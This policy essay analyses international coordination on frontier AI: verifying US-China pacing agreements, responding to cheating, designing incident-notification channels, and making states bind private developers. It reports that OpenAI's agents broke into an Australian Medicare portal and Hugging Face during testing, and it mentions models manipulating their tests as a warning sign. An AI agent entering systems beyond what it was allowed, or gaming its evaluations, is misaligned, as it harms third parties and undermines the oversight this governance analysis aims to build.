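States that cannot yet verify a strict limit could begin with a modest one. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei proposes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause. The highest levels would depend on verification that does not exist yet, but governments could already exchange lists of large data centers and allow inspections at a few of them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and exercises in which experts try to defeat the checks. These trials would give both sides experience before much depended on the results.

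Small steps also limit what a state can lose if its rival cheats. In the earlier bargaining example, spreading the shift of power over six stages preserved the bargain. Each side could wait for proof that the other had completed one step before taking the next.

A fixed final step would weaken this arrangement. Suppose the agreement has ten steps, each worth one point to both states, and cheating on any step earns two extra points but ends the cooperation. A state that cheats on the first step gives up nine later points, but on the last step it has nothing left to lose, so it cheats. If both sides foresee this, cooperating on the ninth step earns no later reward either, and by the same reasoning cooperation can unravel back to the first step. The states need some continuing benefit that they would lose by cheating at the end.

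The Collaborative could offer access to AI systems as such a benefit, but a leading state has little need for that access. None of the four institutions has the task of matching one state's concessions to another's.

### When a state breaks the limit

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months when no agreement limits it. If one state breaks the agreement and its rival finds out six months later, the cheater has had time for one and a half doublings, so its capability is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the starting level. The table compares the cheater with a rival that has stood still and with one that has kept to a limit of one doubling a year.

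| Time until discovery | Cheater compared with a rival that stood still | Cheater compared with a rival that doubled once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 16 times |

If the rival that paused resumes at full speed as soon as the cheating is discovered, it remains six months behind, and the ratio stays at 2.8. To restore the balance, the cheater would have to stop for six months while its rival caught up. This would resemble the old European practice of "compensation", but a state that had just broken one promise might refuse. Two more months of argument over the evidence would raise the ratio to 4.

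Governments have often been much slower. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The radar gave Moscow no decisive advantage in that time, but a six-year delay in the example would allow 18 doublings.

The example assumes that cheating brings the full benefit of unrestricted development, and that twice the capability is worth a great deal in practice. Both assumptions may be false. Still, the example suggests that states should largely settle in advance how to respond to suspected cheating. The agreement could specify what evidence is sufficient, how quickly the accused state must answer, and what the others may do next. SALT I and the ABM Treaty had a joint commission where the two sides discussed suspected violations in private, which made it easier to clear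 up misunderstandings. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a state refuses inspection, the others could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

Chips that stop working without a regularly renewed license could make the response almost immediate. One design that Ansari describes would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance when the license expired. But whoever controlled the licenses could use them for blackmail. China would be unlikely to accept an American off-switch in its data centers, and the United States would not accept a Chinese one. Some engineers propose requiring a majority of governments, or all of them, to approve switching off chips, but requiring unanimity would let a government that cheated veto its own punishment.

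The Governance Organization could establish whether a breach had occurred. Its strongest penalty in the 2023 paper, a ban on AI imports, would hardly deter a government that expected a decisive lead. The other states would have to impose any stronger penalty themselves.

### Changing the agreement or leaving it

An agreement with fixed technical limits would soon be out of date. At one doubling every four months, the five-year term of SALT I would cover 15 doublings, a more than 30,000-fold increase. Governments would have to revise the definitions at least every year. They could use the Commission's assessments and the Governance Organization's experience with standards to do this, though international standard-setting is slow.

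States are also more willing to join an agreement they can leave. The Washington treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, and the ABM Treaty required six months'. A notice period protects the remaining members only if the limits and inspections continue until it ends. Even then, the departing state could use the notice period to buy chips and build data centers, then start training as soon as it ended. An AI agreement might therefore need to restrict large new construction during the notice period, which would make states more reluctant to join.

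No exit clause solves the commitment problem, because none can make a state stay once it has become much stronger.

### Who wants mutual restraint in 2026?

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, which opposes the letter. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* supports the effort and argues that verification would let both countries pace automated AI development without naively trusting each other.

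Dossier replies that an agreement with China would be impossible to verify and would slow only the United States. It notes that AI development does not give off gases for satellites to detect. Large data centers do give off heat, so Dossier overstates how easily China could hide them. Its doubts about verifying what happens inside them are better supported, since most tools for checking that are unfinished and China would have to let inspectors in.

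Amodei's essay followed in September. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators with employee-like access at every leading AI company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wants to slow progress rather than halt it, and hopes that another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies. He also supports tighter controls on chip exports to China.

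These aims conflict if China sees the agreement as a way to keep it behind. In a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, discussed in The New Indian Express, the leader may pause while the state behind it sprints. The trailing state stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, evidence about shared dangers would do more for restraint than export controls. The Commission could help provide that evidence. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci similarly suggests that Amodei should emphasize what both sides stand to lose.

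Export controls may also make an agreement seem less necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that international cooperation might not be needed if strong chip controls and protection for model weights preserved the American lead. But that lead would have to last, and Ansari cites a model in which excessively strict controls push the rival to develop its own technology sooner.

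The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's plan within two days, but President Trump did not. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that takes this view presents an enforcement problem, so inspections alone would not be enough to make it slow down.

The reaction in Chinese state media was also hostile. The Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper article does not commit the Chinese government, which has since agreed with Washington to share warnings of serious incidents. But Boudreaux and colleagues would expect this reaction to a plan that appears to preserve a rival's lead.

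Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, thinks an agreement could work without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests. If the signs showed that dangerous capabilities were developing faster than safeguards, specified work would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to carry serious enough risks and consequences that complying is in each state's interest.

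Her proposal would require less of governments at first, because nobody has to slow down until the warning signs appear. But the states would need to see those signs in each other's laboratories, where most of the evidence is secret. They would also have to set the trigger well below the danger level. If capability doubles every four months and inspectors measure it every three months, it can rise by 68% between measurements. The state in the lead when a warning appeared would have the most to lose by stopping and the strongest motive to dispute the measurement.

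Companies have meanwhile begun to limit themselves. According to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that draws partly on Reuters, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models took 120 days to build and no work on the next could begin during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and 60 to 90 days by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could continue working with older models.

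A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of self-improvement, because an evaluator inside the company can record when a model was finished and when its developers first used it for research. Foreign governments would still have to decide whether to believe that evaluator. Wagman makes the same point about Amodei's evaluators in general, arguing that they can show what happens inside a company, but that neither Beijing nor Washington would know whether a laboratory elsewhere in the other country was continuing in secret.

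## Who coordinates when an AI emergency crosses borders?

An AI accident can cross a border in minutes, much faster than governments can negotiate limits on AI development, which could take years. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into an Australian government portal, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers. After such an accident, governments have to find out what happened, warn whoever is at risk and stop the damage, sometimes before anyone knows whose system caused it.

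### Six steps, and where silence pays

| Step | What has to happen | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that an AI system is causing harm | Missing information |
| Classification | Governments agree on how serious the incident is | Coordination |
| Notification | Whoever knows about it warns those at risk | A reason to stay silent |
| Attribution | Investigators establish whose system it was and whether anyone intended the harm | A reason to stay silent |
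| Containment | Operators stop the system and repair the weaknesses it used | Coordination, though a shutdown costs the owner money |
| Review | Investigators explain the causes so that others can prevent a repeat | A reason to stay silent |

Classifying AI emergencies by severity is largely a coordination problem, because any scale works if everyone uses the same one. Nuclear regulators have had a common scale since 1990 that rates events from 1 to 7. The United States and China have no common scale for AI. Even with one, states would argue about individual cases if a high rating obliged them to act.

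Containment also works better when governments act together. If copies of an agent are running on rented servers in five countries and only four shut them down, the agent can keep running in the fifth. Few governments would gain by allowing that, but they need to know whom to call and what to ask for.

Notification is harder because a government that reports an accident admits fault and may reveal what its companies' AI can do. A victim also has reasons to stay silent, since a report shows where its defenses failed.

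A hypothetical example shows when a government is better off hiding an AI accident. Suppose it learns that an agent from one of its companies has entered another country's network. If it reports this, it loses 2 points. If it stays silent, it loses 10 points if the other country finds out and nothing otherwise, so it is better off silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Now suppose the other country also imposes a 5-point penalty for the accident itself, whether or not it received a warning. The government then loses 7 points if it reports and 15 if it is found out, so it is better off silent up to a 47% chance of discovery. If the other country instead adds a 10-point penalty only for concealment, that threshold falls to 10%. Governments that want early warnings therefore have to treat accidents leniently and punish cover-ups severely.

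### Two intrusions in 2026

| Incident | Date | What happened | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI's agents gain access | 0 |
| Medicare portal | September 10 | The Australian government receives word of it | 84 |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | OpenAI's agents begin the intrusion | 0 |
| Hugging Face | July 13 | The intrusion ends | 2 |
| Hugging Face | July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
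| Hugging Face | July 20 | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source | 9 |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Because OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, it had better records of their activity than anyone else, but it still took four days after the disclosure to connect them to the attack. No international body had the task of asking developers to search their records. One that received Hugging Face's report on July 16 could have asked every leading developer to do so that day.

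The Medicare dates don't show when OpenAI discovered the access, so it is unclear how much of the delay was slow detection and how much was slow notification. The company needed better monitoring if it found the access in September, or a stronger reason to report it, such as a legal duty, if it found it in June. By September 10 OpenAI had known for 52 days that its agents could break into other organizations' systems, which was reason enough to look for earlier victims.

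Review after an incident has gone somewhat further. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), the UN's new scientific panel on AI concluded that the Hugging Face breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards. The panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI, and it assessed the breach after it was over, which is what such a body can do.

### If the target had been a rival's infrastructure

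Neither case set rival powers against each other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

If the July agents had entered the control systems of a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators might have traced the traffic to American servers by July 14 and asked Washington for an explanation. OpenAI would not have had the answer until July 20. An American official who denied any American involvement in good faith would have appeared to be lying six days later. The safest reply would have been "We don't know yet," but it would not have been very reassuring.

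A correct explanation might not have been enough either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. An innocent American government would always say the intrusion was an accident, but a guilty one might say the same 80% of the time. After hearing this, Beijing should still put the chance of an attack at about 17%. If the explanation came with the agents' activity logs and a list of every machine they had entered, which a guilty government might provide only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2.4%. A crisis line is therefore probably much more useful if the two sides have agreed beforehand on what evidence to exchange, but that evidence could expose the developer's secrets.

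The same difficulty would arise if Chinese AI agents entered an American network. Washington would want to know whether a private company or the Chinese state had sent them. Beijing, for its part, might not see American companies as separate from their government, since some Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

AI can also cause a crisis without entering anyone's network. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's description, and people inside the military may have overstated or understated the danger. But if it is roughly right, a channel for reporting stray agents would have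 missed the most serious US-China AI incident of the year.

### What sets off a warning

Older arrangements for nuclear weapons, navies, reactors and disease differ most in what triggers them.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who communicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | An "emergency", with no definition | The two leaders | Neither has a duty to send a message |
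| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships or aircraft | The two navies | It covers only conduct at sea |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | The state with the accident, to other states and the IAEA | That state makes the first judgment, and reporting weapons accidents is optional |
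| WHO emergency rules, 2005 | Two "yes" answers to four questions about a health event | Governments, to the WHO | Late reports carry no penalty |

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the planes but could not tell why they were there. An AI channel would similarly have to let one country explain an intrusion that the other had already noticed.

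The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other, and a collision could have started a fight neither government wanted. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set common signals and had the navies meet every year to review incidents, so officers could settle most complaints without involving national leaders. According to *International AI Institutions*, Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others cite this precedent for an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement". It would reduce the risk that autonomous military systems accidentally start a conflict, and make it clearer how far people intended a machine's actions.

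When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government had no duty to report it and said nothing publicly until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention, which requires a state to promptly report the time, place and nature of an accident that meets the trigger. The Convention has no strong penalty, but any neighbor with a detector can find the radiation, so the chance of discovery in the calculation above is high. A foreign AI agent, by contrast, may leave traces only in the victim's logs and the developer's.

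The WHO's rules are the best developed of the four. A government must assess whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it might lead to restrictions on trade or travel. If at least two of these are true, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, which makes it harder for a government to stay silent. The WHO's director-general then decides, with advice from a committee, whether to declare an international emergency.

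An emergency declaration can come late, as it did in 2014, when Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March and the WHO declared an emergency in August. Reporting can also hurt the country that does it. Within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Similarly, if a state reported a dangerous AI model, other countries might block its companies' products.

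### The Geotechnology Stability Board

The political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, an institution closer to those that regulate finance. It would coordinate national regulators and international standard-setters to keep fast changes in AI from destabilizing relations between states. *International AI Institutions* adds that the Board might stop technology companies from moving to countries with weak rules, take responsibility for open-source AI and censor uploads of highly dangerous models.

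The obvious model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. It brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to look for weaknesses that could spread between countries. It is not based on a treaty and cannot compel its members to act.

The board's preparations for bank failures are probably its most useful lesson for AI. Under its standards, regulators from a large bank's home country meet regularly with regulators from the main foreign countries where it operates, and they plan together for its collapse. A similar group for OpenAI might have included American and Australian officials who already knew each other and had agreed on what to share before anything went wrong. But such groups don't bind the home government. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead of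 using the plan that regulators had prepared.

A board of this kind could help with classification, containment and review, where countries mostly want to match each other's actions. It would help less with notification. Financial regulators can demand a bank's books, but few AI regulators had comparable powers when Bremmer and Suleyman made their proposal in 2023. *International AI Institutions* also questions emergency bodies in general, because countermeasures may be too slow or too difficult once a dangerous system is in use. For example, removing an open model from a website doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

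### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US-China incident channel is the closest thing to an emergency arrangement between the leading AI powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared it in about eight hours of talks in New York in September 2026. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments issued nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference was that Washington replaced the "AI" in Beijing's text with "SI", short for "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

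By late November, there was still no sign that the channel was operating. Bessent outlined incident warnings and shared testing methods in his November 10 speech but, VOA noted, did not say whether the channel was working. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the notification mechanism as something the governments had agreed "in principle to explore", with its scope and operation still unclear. The Board of Trade, which came out of the same series of summits, had already held its first formal meeting on November 13.

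Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a definition of an AI incident. In New York, the United States proposed notices about incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), but this leaves open what affects national security. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, wonders whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

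*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Both men have the authority to reach their presidents quickly. But their main responsibilities are economic, and neither commands the soldiers or intelligence officers who would judge whether an intrusion was an attack. Either man may also be asleep or travelling when an emergency begins, and either may leave office.

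The United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, separate from their planned AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI incident that looked like an attack might need both lines. Even with a line in place, the other government may not answer. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

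Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, published a more complete design in September, drafted with the help of OpenAI's model Astra. Bessent and He would lead the dialogue, and deputies would keep working between quarterly meetings, probably in Geneva. China's military and security ministries would take part, because Bishop argues that a dialogue limited to civilian regulators could not deal with some of the most dangerous risks. Bishop doubts that the politics will allow his plan. The United States and China already held one official meeting on AI in Geneva, in May 2024, but it produced no lasting arrangement for incidents.

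### Human control of military decisions

Bessent described the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions in two ways when he spoke to CNBC on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If only the second, narrower version holds, a drone could still open fire on its own in a minor clash, which could then escalate.

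China's public account was less specific. Its state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning military decisions. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

Xi and President Biden had made a pledge with a clearer subject in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no formal talks followed, according to a New York Times investigation that the Bulgarian news site Actualno relays in *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети* ("American AI could destroy China's nuclear missiles"). The investigation drew on more than 100 Chinese studies. Some of the researchers feared that AI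 would help the United States find Chinese missiles and speed up its decisions in a crisis, which would leave its rivals less time to react. Less time to react would also mean less time to use a hotline.

Officers were in charge throughout the reported incident with the Chinese vessel, and the danger came from their belief in a mistaken answer, so human involvement did not prevent it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

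### Does a hotline need a threshold?

The Tribune argues that the US-China channel can do little without a shared definition of an incident, because neither side would know when to use it. It says the 1963 US-Soviet hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

War on the Rocks accepts that the channel has no enforcement or verification, but proposes judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and accidental escalation less likely. Bessent has similarly described the channel's purpose as a move toward transparency.

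The history of the hotline partly supports this reply. Its founders did not define an emergency, and Johnson's message about the *Liberty* concerned aircraft heading to a damaged ship, which no list of nuclear incidents would have included. Detailed triggers came eight years later, in a separate 1971 agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and of any unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems. Washington and Beijing could likewise open the line now and negotiate the definitions later.

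But the reply works best when both governments can already see that something is wrong. If China's power grid is failing, Beijing can call Washington without an agreed threshold. When only one government knows about an accident, the other doesn't know to ask, so a warning depends on whether the first feels obliged to give one. A duty to report needs a trigger, so the lack of a definition does the most harm in cases like the Medicare intrusion.

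A precise threshold would also let governments stay silent about anything just below it, and a list written in 2026 might omit kinds of accidents that first occur in 2028. The WHO's method of asking several broad questions would stay useful for longer. An AI version might ask whether a system acted outside its operator's control, whether it entered a network abroad, whether the other government could mistake the incident for an attack, and whether the same fault could recur elsewhere. If two yes answers required a government to give notice within 24 hours, the Medicare intrusion would probably have qualified on the day someone in authority learned of it. But the US government could have met that deadline only if OpenAI had told it about the intrusion.

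A direct line between Washington and Beijing also leaves out most of the countries where an accident could begin or do damage. Yang points out that Chinese models accounted for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by September 2026, and for about two-thirds in what the company calls the Global South. A user in Kenya could run a Chinese model on an American cloud service and damage a network in Brazil. American and Chinese officials might then discuss the incident while the Brazilian operator was still trying to find out whom to call.

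## How can an agreement among states bind private AI developers?

When an AI system causes harm abroad, a private company usually has the evidence and the means to stop it, but companies do not sign treaties. Under an agreement on AI, each state therefore has to accept an obligation and then make the developers under its authority comply.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 relies on member states to regulate plant operators. Each member must inspect its nuclear power plants, prohibit anyone from running one without a license, and be able to suspend a license. The members review one another's reports every few years, but no international inspector can shut a plant down.

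States have barely begun the first step for AI. On September 22, 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, called on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities. The same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected global control of AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Many of the leading developers are American, so an agreement without the United States could bind them only through the foreign countries where they work or sell.

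### Where the second step fails

A regulator usually knows less than the company it oversees. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out that a few private organizations have most of the expertise needed to write AI standards. By their figures, the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American companies invested about $47 billion. Aviation shows the danger of relying on a company's knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

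A government may also depend on a company it regulates for revenue, technology or military power. Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the AI company Cohere shortly before both signed a declaration on AI safety, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* If Canadian regulators had to stop Cohere's main product, the government would damage its own investment. Many AI laws also exempt military work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the EU's AI Act as the clearest example, and adds that the separate rules for defense are often unpublished. An agreement that relied on civilian regulators would not cover what a developer builds only for its own country's armed forces.

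Finally, a company can move its business to a state outside the agreement. Under the law of the sea treaty, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed needs a state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In 2025 it applied for permits from the United States instead, which had never joined the treaty. An AI developer would find it harder to move its staff and data centers, but it can rent computing power abroad. It can also copy a finished model to another country, and running the model there would take far less computing power than training it did.

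### Licenses under an international standard

Licensing is the most direct way to carry an international standard into national law. An international body would write minimum requirements, and each state would forbid its developers to train or release a model above a stated threshold until a national regulator had approved it. The regulator could attach conditions to the license and suspend it. Licensing also eases the information problem, because the developer has to produce evidence of safety before it can proceed, whereas without a license requirement the regulator has to discover a violation before it can act.

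If regulators license only the release of a model, they act too late when the developer is already using it internally or it causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If they license training instead, they have to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. They could require both licenses, with further tests during training, but each approval would add delay and require expert staff.

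China has something close to a license for release. Since 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if those services can influence public opinion. The system mainly controls content, and it does not cover models that companies do not release. Neither the EU nor the United States requires a license to train a frontier model.

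National licensing works only if other countries do not undercut it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes linking domestic rules to an international agency and backing them with a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would track their own advanced chips and refuse to export large quantities to states the agency had not found compliant. A developer that moved to a country with lax rules would then struggle to get enough chips. This would work only while members controlled most of the chip supply.

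### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would put the pressure on governments through a certification body, the International AI Organization, which would examine whether a country had adopted the international standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force already does something similar for money laundering. It reviews a country's laws and assesses how well its system achieves 11 outcomes.

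National regulators would still deal with the companies. They could respond quickly to a violation. Foreign inspectors would not need to see a developer's models, which should make the scheme more acceptable to states that fear losing their secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but it publishes audits of national aviation authorities, and other countries can act on them. In 2015 ICAO flagged a serious safety concern in Thailand, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded the country's safety rating later that year. Thai airlines could not start new services to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in 2025. The airlines suffered for their government's failings, which gave them a reason to press for better oversight.

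For AI, certified countries would apply pressure by banning imports from uncertified ones. Members could also withhold chips. Suppose a country earns 10 points a year from AI exports, and lax rules save its companies 2 points. If the countries enforcing the ban buy a share *f* of those exports, the country loses 10*f* points by staying uncertified, so it is better off joining once *f* exceeds 20%. A country whose companies sell mostly at home might earn only 3 points from exports, and it would not join until *f* exceeded about 67%. If it earned less than 2 points from exports, no import ban would be enough to make it join.

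Each member would like to keep importing cheap or useful uncertified AI while the others exclude it. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that let in uncertified AI would itself lose access to the other members' markets. States could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. This works well against a small member, but if the offender were the United States or China, the others would have to stop buying from one of their main suppliers of AI.

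An import ban is also harder to apply to software than to aircraft. A government can block an uncertified chatbot, but it may be unable to tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to write code or design a drug. Trade law is a smaller obstacle. The United States imposed a similar ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from shrimp fishing. Judges at the World Trade Organization faulted it in 1998 for applying the ban unevenly, but accepted a revised version in 2001.

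ICAO's audits did not prevent the FAA from relying too heavily on Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on March 11, 2019, the EU on March 12 and the United States on March 13. Foreign regulators could protect their own airspace without waiting for the manufacturer's home government. AI regulators would need the same ability to reject a product, even if it comes from a certified country.

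Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, that a few major players could start it before there was wide agreement. The plan covers only civilian AI because its designers expect military arms control to take much longer.

### Making a state answer for its companies

International law does not usually treat a private company's conduct as an act of its home state, unless the company exercises public authority or acts under the state's direction or control. But a state can be responsible for failing to take reasonable care (due diligence) when activity on its territory threatens serious harm abroad.

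The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded compensation and set rules for how the smelter had to operate. The decision applied to the company because Canada accepted the tribunal's authority, but it came more than a decade after the complaints began.

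Under this rule, Australia could hold the United States responsible for OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian government portal in June 2026 only by showing that the United States had failed to take reasonable care. Showing that an American company's agents had caused harm would not be enough. Governments have not agreed on what reasonable care requires for frontier AI, and an international standard could give a tribunal a benchmark for judging a government's conduct. Australia would also need a tribunal with jurisdiction, and the United States has not accepted the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since the 1980s.

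The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorize and continually supervise private space activities. A later convention makes a "launching state" pay for damage on the ground even if that state was not careless. More than one state can count as the launching state, including the one that paid for the launch and the one whose territory the rocket left. A similar AI treaty could make both the developer's home state and the state where it trained the model liable, so moving the training abroad would not free either government of responsibility. Leading AI states would bear most of that liability, so they would have the most reason to refuse such a treaty.

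### Companies as signatories

Companies can also make promises directly to governments. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Two broader declarations followed in the autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris call for AI safety and security.

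| | White House Accord, September 29 | Paris call, November 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Developers' duties | Monitor models, have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the controls, and give oversight to an independent board committee | Disclose capabilities and known risks, admit independent evaluators, be able to interrupt models, and strengthen internal oversight |
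| Governments' duties | None in the four layers of oversight | Clarify liability for large-scale harm and give whistleblowers secure channels |
| Sanctions | None | None announced |

The Accord's monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies are also meant to prevent their models from breaking into other systems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the internal team and the outside evaluator report to the company's board committee, which must make sure the problems they find are fixed. The Accord creates no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient evaluator, and outsiders would have trouble comparing the results.

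Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms partly as an instruction to companies to police themselves. The text does leave room for later laws based on the same measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. If Congress made the outside evaluation compulsory and gave a regulator access to the results, the companies would already have many of the necessary systems in place.

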